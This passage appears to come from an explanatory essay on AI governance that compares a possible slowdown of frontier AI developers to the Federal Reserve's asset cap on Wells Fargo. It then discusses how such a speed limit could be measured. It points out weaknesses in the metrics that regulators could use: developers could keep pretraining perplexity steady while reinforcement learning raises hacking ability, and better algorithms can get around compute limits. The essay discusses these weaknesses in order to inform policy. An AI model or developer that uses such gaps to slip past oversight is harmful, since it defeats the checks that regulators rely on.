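Bank regulators have slowed down a single company before. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance. The cap lasted until June 2025 and gave Wells Fargo a strong reason to fix the problems its supervisors had found, which Silicon Valley Bank lacked.

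But Wells Fargo's competitors were free to grow in the meantime, which illustrates the main argument against slowing down a frontier developer. If only the most careful developers slow down, less careful ones will take the lead, perhaps in countries with no monitors. A slowdown would have to cover every leading developer, and each would need to be able to check that the others were complying.

A speed limit on AI progress would also require a way to measure speed. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken after pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers can calculate it easily and compare it over time. But much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which happens later, so a developer could keep perplexity steady while its models became much better at hacking. A limit on computing power has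 a similar weakness, since better algorithms can get more out of the same computers. Tests of dangerous capabilities would measure the risk more directly, but monitors would have to replace them as quickly as models outgrew them.
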